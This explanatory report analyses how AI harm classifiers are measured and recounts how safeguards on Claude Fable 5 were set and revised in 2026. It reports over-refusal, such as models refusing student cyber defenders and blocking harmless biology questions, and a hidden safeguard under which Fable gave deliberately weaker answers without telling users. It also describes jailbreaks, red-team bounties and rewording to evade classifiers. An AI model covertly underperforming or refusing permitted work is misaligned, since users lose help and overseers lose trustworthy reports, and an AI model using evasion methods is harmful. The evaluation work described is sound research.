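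Sharma and colleagues chose that system's thresholds by first limiting false alarms, measured as refusals. They then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The limits applied to two public collections of prompts, including WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT. On WildChat's longer conversations, for example, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point. Other limits would have given different refusal and hit rates with the same classifiers.

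Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented the next version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). This version refused 0.05 percent of queries and needed about one-fortieth of the computation of the system they compared it with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop in refusals.

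That comparison is not direct, because the 0.38 percent is a share of conversations and the 0.05 percent is a share of queries. If the conversations in the 2025 sample averaged five queries each, 0.38 percent of conversations would be about 0.08 percent of queries. The two systems also covered different weapons and guarded different models.

Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper has a better comparison. They built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073 percent of queries in live traffic. The new system refused about a third fewer. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer than the new system, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent.

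The big improvement was in computation, which the new system cuts by a factor of about 29 compared with the older one. The fortyfold saving is relative to one of the intermediate designs, which used 50 percent more computation than the older system. Anthropic puts the new system's extra computation at roughly 1 percent.

### A cheap probe and a second classifier

The final system is a cascade. While the model reads a conversation and writes its reply, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small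 separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

The probe scores every exchange. If the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both results, weighting the probe at 55 percent and the second classifier at 45 percent. If the final score is too high, the system refuses the request or stops the reply.

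During a month of testing on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. Without it, the probe would have blocked about 1 exchange in 18 at the same threshold.

The probe can have such a high false-alarm rate because its false alarms use only a little computation. Its misses are much more serious, because the second classifier doesn't check exchanges that the probe lets through, so the whole system's hit rate can't be higher than the probe's. The cost-based rule therefore sets the probe's threshold very low. Doubling the share of exchanges it escalates would roughly double the computation the safeguards use, from about 1 to about 2 percent of the computation needed to run the model.

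The probe replaced a small separate classifier that Cunningham and colleagues used in an earlier cascade. That classifier sent about 10 percent of traffic to a second classifier and cost a third as much to run per exchange as the second one. But because it ran on every exchange, it accounted for about 77 percent of the system's total cost.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is evidence about misses. The probe and the separate classifier could still raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges. Alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

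### Refusals per exchange and per session

A rate of 0.05 percent sounds negligible, but it applies to each exchange (a user's message and the model's reply), and people often have many exchanges in one sitting. If each exchange has a chance f of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of n exchanges is

share of sessions interrupted = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

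| False-alarm rate per exchange | 10 exchanges | 100 exchanges | 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent per exchange would interrupt about 5 percent of 100-exchange sessions and 39 percent of 1,000-exchange sessions. Few people send a thousand messages in a sitting, but an AI agent on a long programming task may call its model that often, and a single refusal can stop the task. A developer who wanted to interrupt only 1 in 100 of the 1,000-exchange sessions would need a false-alarm rate fifty times lower.

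The formula assumes that false alarms occur at random, but real ones are concentrated among certain users. Suppose that 1 percent of users, such as toxicologists and chemistry students, have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and everyone else's is zero. The average is still 0.05 percent. If every session lasts 100 exchanges, false alarms interrupt only about 1 percent of sessions, instead of the 5 percent the formula predicts, but that includes nearly every session of the toxicologists and chemistry students. They would probably stop using the product, which would lower the average false-alarm rate.

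Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable on chemistry questions. As with the sepsis alarm, a developer needs separate false-alarm rates for the groups most likely to be affected, and should also count how many users are refused more than once in a week.

### What a refusal rate on live traffic counts

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05 percent as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which includes any refusals of harmful ones. In terms of the base rate b, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f:

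refusal rate = f × (1 − b) + h × b

With the hypothetical company's base rate of 1 harmful query in 100,000 and hit rate of 90 percent, a 0.05 percent refusal rate is almost the same as the false-alarm rate, because only about 2 percent of refusals are correct. If 1 query in 2,500 is harmful, 72 percent of refusals are correct and the false-alarm rate is only 0.014 percent. The published refusal rate would be the same in both cases. It is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but someone has to read a sample of the refused queries to estimate how far below that limit the true rate is.

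Changes in the refusal rate over time are ambiguous in the same way. If a new jailbreak spreads and more people try it, the refusal rate goes up even though the classifier is making no more mistakes. A developer who responded by raising the threshold would let through more of the jailbreak attempts.

The 0.05 percent also comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored live traffic in the background without blocking anything. This is a good way to measure false alarms before they affect users, and it lets a developer compare several thresholds on the same traffic. But once the system blocks requests, some users will rephrase and try again and others will give up, so the refusal rate in actual use may differ.

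### Estimating misses

To count misses, reviewers have to find harmful exchanges among those the classifier did not flag. The hypothetical company's classifier misses 10 harmful exchanges a day and leaves about 9.99 million exchanges unflagged, so reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged exchanges, on average, to find one miss. A random sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.01 misses.

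Finding no harmful exchanges in the sample would be very weak evidence that the classifier misses few of them. By the usual 95 percent confidence limit, up to 3 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges could still be harmful. At that rate, the classifier would miss about 3,000 harmful exchanges a day, and its hit rate would be 3 percent instead of 90.

Sampling just below the threshold is more efficient, because missed harmful exchanges are more concentrated there. If the classifier's scores follow the bell curves, about 38,000 harmless exchanges a day score within half a standard deviation below the threshold, along with about 6 of the 10 missed harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 from this band would contain about 1.6 misses on average, more than 150 times as many as a sample of the same size from all unflagged traffic. Multiplying the band's size by the harmful share of the sample gives an estimate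 of the number of misses in the band.

Reading 10,000 exchanges at five minutes each still takes more than 800 hours, so a company would probably have a more expensive classifier pick out the suspicious ones first. The method also misses harmful requests that score far below the threshold, so its estimate of the hit rate is too high by an unknown amount. If reviewers spent a small part of their reading time on a random sample of the remaining traffic, they would have at least some chance of discovering a common kind of harmful request that the classifier doesn't recognize at all.

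A developer can also test the classifier with requests already known to be harmful, as in the planted tests for human reviewers. With 1,000 of these requests, the developer can measure a hit rate near 90 percent to within about 2 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues ran a large test of this kind with automated jailbreak attempts. The guarded model refused more than 95 percent of the attempts that differed from the training examples, while the unguarded model refused 14 percent. Such a rate holds only for the kinds of attack that testers thought to include.

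Paying people to break the system is a more demanding planted test, because they invent new attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs this way. They recorded a serious vulnerability when a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
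|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence that it is the best of the four. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. Anthropic also changed the testing conditions between campaigns by raising the rewards and replacing half of the questions.

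The result also depends on who the testers are. No paid tester found a jailbreak that worked against the cascade of two separate classifiers on all eight questions, but experts outside the reward program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### When people adapt to the detector

Cracked welds don't adapt to a factory's scanner, but people who want harmful help can change how they ask. If they find wording that the classifier scores lower, the scores for harmful requests move closer to those for harmless ones. A hit rate measured last month may then be too high today, even if the company has changed nothing.

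For the hypothetical classifier, a shift of one standard deviation would cut the hit rate from 90 to 61 percent, and a shift of two would cut it to 24 percent. The company would see almost no sign of this, because the false-alarm rate would not change. Daily flags would fall from 10,090 to about 10,061 in the first case and 10,024 in the second, a drop smaller than the ordinary variation from what harmless users talk about.

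People can also try again, and someone who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of getting through, has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason Sharma and colleagues concentrated on jailbreaks that work on nearly every question in a subject. They argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers at many steps of a dangerous process, so one lucky answer is much less useful than a method that keeps working. On this view, a hit rate per exchange gives too much weight to isolated misses and too little to repeatable ones.

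A reported hit rate for a harm classifier should include the test date and a description of the attacks used, and the developer has to keep measuring it. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular testing by people, because automated tests can lead developers to fit the system to a limited set of cases. They also recommend testing the whole system, since software faults can make a good classifier ineffective. In the 2025 tests, one attack that seemed to work on every question had succeeded only because a fault let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

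### Comparing systems on both errors

A developer choosing between classifiers, or between a classifier and training the model itself to refuse, needs to know the rates of both false alarms and misses. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using harmless and harmful prompts from four public test sets. A model's over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it refuses, and corresponds to a false-alarm rate. Its harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts it answers unsafely, and corresponds to a miss rate.

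| Model (on OR-Bench) | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the two rates were nearly uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a high refusal rate is a poor sign of safety, and the Airavata figures support that conclusion.

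The trade-off between the two errors holds for any single detector, but these models also differ in separation, which can hide the trade-off when they are all plotted on one graph. With 21 models, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

The audit also illustrates that misses are much harder to measure than false alarms, even when the testers know which prompts are harmful. Two language models judged every reply. Their estimates of over-refusal agreed almost perfectly across the tested models (r = 0.99), but their estimates of harmful compliance agreed poorly (r = 0.36). For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent. The judges disagreed mostly about replies that came with warnings or helped only indirectly.

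*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared detectors more fairly by matching their false alarms. A model's refusals give a single point on the ROC graph, whereas a monitor that produces scores can always catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts. The paper therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared how many harmful prompts the monitors and the model's refusals caught.

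They did this for 15 open models, using 2,248 prompts that other researchers or a language model had reworded to make harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look alarming. The typical model refused 4.5 percent of the harmless prompts. Several of the monitors read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
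| Classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in the prompt | 24% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations at the end of the user's request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations just before the reply begins | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40% |

All of the activation monitors looked nearly perfect on prompts from the same sources as the training examples, with areas under the ROC curve of at least 0.998. Those tests couldn't show which monitor would stay accurate when the wording changed.

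Reading the activations just before the reply gave the best result in the table, but Mishra and colleagues argue that these activations mostly reflect the model's own decision about whether to refuse. A monitor that reads them will tend to pass harmful requests that the model has been persuaded to answer, so it isn't an independent check. Much of the monitor's apparent gain also arose because the researchers detected refusals by searching replies for standard phrases. When they audited 135 of the replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help.

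This raises a question about Anthropic's probe but doesn't settle it, because the monitors in this study read only the prompt, while the probe keeps scoring as the model writes and learned from far more examples. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe's errors with those of separate classifiers. A developer judging how much protection the probe adds would also find it useful to know how often it catches harmful exchanges that the model would otherwise have answered.

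Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate has limits too. Only about 24 flagged harmless prompts determined the threshold for each model, so the results are fairly noisy. The researchers also compared the monitors at a false-alarm rate of 4.5 percent, which is 90 times Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05 percent, and a detector that does better at one false-alarm rate can do worse at another. To compare monitors as precisely at 0.05 percent, the researchers would have needed about 48,000 harmless prompts.

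The choice of harmless prompts used to set the threshold also matters. When Mishra and colleagues used only the alarming-sounding ones, one activation monitor caught far more than the model's own refusals did. But at that threshold it also flagged 59 percent of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 4 percent for the refusals. Cunningham and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They set the older design and the single classifier that reads both sides to each refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, but on live traffic the older design refused nearly twice as many queries as the single classifier.

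### Refusals of cyber defenders

People whose legitimate work resembles the hazard are the most likely to face false alarms. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, examined 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All of the requests came from defenders, so the researchers could count every refusal as a false alarm.

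The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, but the rate varied widely. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help making a system more secure and 34.3 percent of those about analyzing malicious software, but none of those about analyzing logs. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.7 times as often as others. They also refused students who mentioned that they were authorized or on the defending team more often, at a rate of 21.8 percent compared with 11.6 percent for others.

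This is strong evidence that false alarms cluster, but weak evidence of how common they are now, because the three models date from 2024 and the refusals came from the models themselves rather than a separate harm classifier.

A refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary on Scale's website, describes the 12.2 percent as outright refusals, but in the paper the figure also includes replies that deflected the question or gave only vague advice.

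Campbell and colleagues found these replies by searching for standard phrases, and checked the method by having people label 200 replies. The search counted 50 percent of them as refusals and the people counted 35 percent, so Campbell and colleagues describe their rates as upper bounds. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the search is itself a detector, and its errors depend on the base rate. From the published agreement figures, one can work out that 35 of the 100 replies it flagged were not refusals, and that 5 of the 100 it passed were. In the full set, it passed about seven times as many replies as it flagged. If the same error shares hold there, about 100 of the 291 flagged replies were not refusals, but it missed about 105 real ones, and the true rate is still about 12 percent. (This estimate is rough, because it depends on only five missed refusals.)

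### Requests that are harmful to a degree

All of these rates depend on someone having labeled each request harmful or harmless. Ordinary signal detection theory requires every case to be one or the other, but many requests don't fit either label. The answer to a defender's question about how a piece of malware stays hidden may be slightly useful to an attacker, while a full working copy would be very useful.

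*Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) proposes a version of signal detection theory in which a case can be a hazard to some degree, s, between 0 and 1, and the response can also have a degree, r. Its main example is air traffic control, where the rule is that two planes are in conflict if they come within five nautical miles of each other at about the same height. Controllers sometimes act on planes that are farther apart. When many aircraft are climbing and descending, a pair eight miles apart may call for urgent action, while a pair six miles apart in level flight may not worry the controller. The paper gives a collision a hazard degree of 1, a separation of five miles 0.9, ten miles 0.5 and twenty miles about 0.

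Each case then counts partly toward several outcomes:

- hit = the smaller of s and r
- miss = s − r, or zero if r is larger
- false alarm = r − s, or zero if s is larger
- correct silence = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

The four values for each request always add up to 1. If a classifier fully blocks (r = 1) a request with a harmfulness of s = 0.4, the result is 0.4 of a hit and 0.6 of a false alarm. If it lets the request through (r = 0), the result is 0.4 of a miss and 0.6 of a correct silence. The hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of 1 − s.

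To see how much the labels matter, suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 requests. Ten are fully harmful and the classifier blocks nine of them. Ninety are harmful to a degree of 0.4 and it blocks 45. The other 900 are harmless and it blocks nine.

| How testers label the 90 borderline requests | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 5.5% |
| Harmful | 54% | 1.0% |
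| Harmful to a degree of 0.4 | 59% | 3.8% |

The classifier makes the same 1,000 decisions in every row, but one developer could truthfully publish a hit rate of 90 percent and another 54 percent, depending on what each counts as harmful. A similar difference in definition probably explains much of the disagreement between the two judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit.

The graded version can also score responses between blocking and answering. If the developer counts falling back to a less capable model as half a block (r = 0.5), doing so for a request with a harm rating of 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a hit and 0.1 of a false alarm. *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis* (Szalma and Hancock, 2013) extended the approach to ROC curves, so a developer can compare thresholds using graded labels.

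A degree of harm is different from a probability of harm. A question about lethal doses may be entirely harmless or entirely harmful depending on who is asking, and the classifier lacks information about that person. A question about general laboratory technique may help a dangerous project slightly, whoever asks it. If the classifier only blocks or answers, the arithmetic is the same in both cases. But more information about the user, such as a verified employer, can resolve the uncertainty in the first example and won't make the second any less ambiguous.

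Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of degrees can be subjective, but point out that the cut-offs in ordinary signal detection theory are often arbitrary too. For a harm classifier, several people could grade each test request independently, and the developer could keep their grades instead of reducing them to yes or no. If the developer later changes what it counts as harmful, it can recalculate both error rates at every threshold without relabeling the test set.

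## How the thresholds on Claude Fable 5 were set and reset in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it considered the model too dangerous to offer the public without strong safeguards. It had to decide which subjects its harm classifiers would cover, how likely harm had to be to trigger them, and what users would get when that happened. It revised all three decisions over the next five months. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders have checked few of them.

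| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| June 10 | Anthropic agrees to make a hidden safeguard visible | Possibly more false alarms |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends the model after a US government order | No access for anyone |
| July 1 | Return with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% of one bypass blocked, more ordinary coding flagged |
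| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, which may search for software flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

### The launch settings

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic decided in April not to release an earlier Mythos model to the public because it was so capable at hacking. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers attached. It gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies.

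The classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, as a fallback, and the user saw a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same rerouting at launch.

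In biology and chemistry, Anthropic hardly tried to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and sent most requests in those fields to Opus 4.8. The company wrote in August that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That is a reasonable defense of the launch settings, because biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got the model they would have been using if Anthropic had held Fable back.

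Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. If a session has ten exchanges, 5 percent of sessions is about 0.5 percent of exchanges, which is ten times the refusal rate Anthropic measured for Constitutional Classifiers++. But that system covered only weapons, while Fable's classifiers covered whole subjects that people ask about every day.

### Why fallback justifies a lower threshold

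A fallback does less harm to a harmless user than a refusal does, and under the cost-based rule, less harmful false alarms justify a lower threshold.

The hypothetical AI company's classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful exchanges a day and flags 10,000 harmless ones. If its threshold is the best one when every flag means a refusal, and a fallback burdens a harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal, the rule lowers the threshold by about half a standard deviation. The classifier would then flag about 52,000 harmless exchanges a day but miss only three or four harmful ones instead of ten. The total burden on harmless users would fall by almost half, despite the fivefold rise in flags.

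Fallback also reduces the benefit of each hit, because the attacker gets whatever help Opus provides instead of being refused. The arrangement makes sense only if Opus is much less useful to attackers than Fable, as Anthropic says it is.

The company applies the same reasoning to its other models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback. The more capable Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's, and they send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic considers a miss on the same request more dangerous with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5.

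For some users, a fallback is much more than a tenth as disruptive as a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Fable may then block the conversation again, because the original request is still in it. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can set them off.

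Developers who connect their own software to Claude get no fallback unless they set one up. Without it, a false alarm can stop an automated task.

Anthropic also bills users for requests that its biology, distillation or AI development classifiers block before any answer appears. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic chose those categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September. The cybersecurity classifier isn't among them, so its false-positive rate was presumably higher.

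### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) explains why the classifiers blocked so many harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, and calls this band the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and said it understood that users would find this frustrating.

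In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized attempts to break into a system, code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
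| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders have a use for the same help.

The margin protects against people who disguise their requests. If the hypothetical company added a margin by lowering its threshold by one standard deviation, its false-alarm rate would rise from 0.1 to 1.8 percent. If attackers then found wording that lowered the scores of harmful requests by one standard deviation, the hit rate would fall to 90 percent, compared with 61 percent without the margin.

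Anthropic makes the same argument without the numbers. It says a minor jailbreak gets someone into the safety margin but not as far as the harmful requests beyond it. This holds for jailbreaks that lower the scores a little, but a universal jailbreak, which works on a whole class of harmful requests, would get past any margin that leaves the product usable. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in a reward program had found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

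Neither post estimates what share of the requests in the margin are harmful, so outsiders can't work out the relative weight the margin implies for false alarms and missed harmful requests.

### What the 5 percent average hides

Anthropic's statement that safeguards trigger in under 5 percent of sessions would be true even if 4 percent of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test apparently run soon after the launch, found a similar pattern. It put 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, to Fable 5 through Claude Code. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

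| Subject | Blocked, of 15 questions |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The overall rate of 36 percent depends on how many biology and chemistry questions the tester included. The rates for each subject are more useful, though each is based on only 15 questions. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions. The tester emphasized this gap, but it could easily be due to chance. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes.

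The blocked giraffe question was harmless, so it was a false alarm as this report defines the term. But Anthropic had set the classifier to block most biology. In its system card for Fable 5.1, a document describing the model's safety tests, the company defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. Under that definition, the giraffe question wouldn't count, and a developer can reduce its false positives by declaring that it meant to block more.

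Security researchers had similar complaints. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, saying that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code was enough to set off the safeguards. These reports don't contradict the exam results, because answering a question about computer security differs from doing a security task. But they are individual cases, so they can't show how often such tasks failed.

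Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. When he asked again later, Fable answered normally.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

One safeguard worked differently. When Fable detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, it still answered, but less well than it could and without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described these limits. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

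AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for the same kind of research.

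By the next day Anthropic had agreed to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison reproduced a fuller explanation from Anthropic's developer account. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and so produce very few false positives. This fits the case for a safety margin, since attackers who see a block learn which wording failed and can keep changing it until the score drops below the threshold. They don't get that feedback when the block is hidden, so less margin is needed.

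But a hidden false alarm does more harm than a visible one. The user gets a poor answer, may rely on it, and can't report the mistake because nothing shows that there was one. The harm also extends beyond the 0.03 percent, since anyone doing AI research with Fable would have to wonder whether a weak answer was the model's best. Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals. The company kept it, and flagged requests about a narrow set of AI development tasks now fall back visibly to Opus. By September the category had one of the lowest false-positive rates.

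### The suspension and the stricter classifier

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

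Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. It said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do what Fable had done, and that the technique had only gotten Fable to do routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though the company didn't say how many more.

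That hit rate covers only the one technique the company had trained the classifier to recognize. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already strong and the bypass was harmless, the new classifier prevented little direct harm, while programmers got more false alarms.

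The change is easier to justify if the harm from a miss includes the government's response, since one reported miss had kept Fable from all its users for 19 days. The cost-based rule usually counts only the damage an attacker could do. A developer that may lose its product over a borderline case has reason to set a lower threshold than that damage alone would justify, which shifts part of the burden to its users as false alarms.

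### What the 85 percent fall in biology measures

On August 7, Anthropic released a new biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Flagged requests went to Opus 5. People could ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that virology and toxicology remained off limits.

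Anthropic could have caused such a fall by raising the threshold, narrowing what it wanted to block, or improving the classifier's separation.

The company said it rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. It also said that the classifier had become better at discerning subtle differences, which would be an increase in separation. But at launch the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions, so much of the fall probably comes from no longer blocking schoolwork and medical questions, which are fairly easy to tell apart from virology research once a classifier has examples of both.

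Anthropic could measure the improvement in separation by running both classifiers on the same harmful and dual-use requests and comparing their hit rates. It published no such comparison and no miss rate, saying only that it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content. "Generally" could mean a hit rate of 90 percent or 99.9 percent, and a classifier with the lower rate would miss 100 times as many of these requests.

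If the new classifier still catches nearly everything that Anthropic considers harmful or dual-use, then at most about 15 percent of the biology fallbacks at launch involved such requests, and the other 85 percent or more were for ordinary questions. Far fewer than 15 percent would have come from people who meant harm, because most dual-use requests come from legitimate researchers.

The August post had counted all biology fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later restated the result as an 85 percent fall in how often the biology safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also gave the 85 percent figure in covering the September release, so a reader could mistake one improvement for two.

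### Cybersecurity in September and November

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, reduced cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session by about 60 percent. Anthropic said this was partly because it now allowed people to use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. It also described the figure as a reduction in false positives. In July, however, it had intended to block some searches for flaws, those that other widely available models couldn't do. Allowing requests that the classifier was meant to block changes the policy but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

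Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable at hacking. A wider margin by itself leads to more blocks, but the total fell, so the narrower definition of what to block, better separation or both must have outweighed it. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. They are the same model, and the main difference is that Fable's safeguards sometimes hand a task to Opus. So the safeguards lowered the score by about five points, even with Opus as a fallback, on tasks that presumably harm no one.

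On November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model with two sets of safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in the company's early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. If nearly all blocks were in those two areas, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, though rounding makes that estimate very approximate.

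Multiplying the reductions suggests that Fable 5.2 blocks about 9 percent as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch, and about 16 percent as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did in the summer. The two cybersecurity reductions aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic measured the September one in Claude Code alone and the November one across three products.

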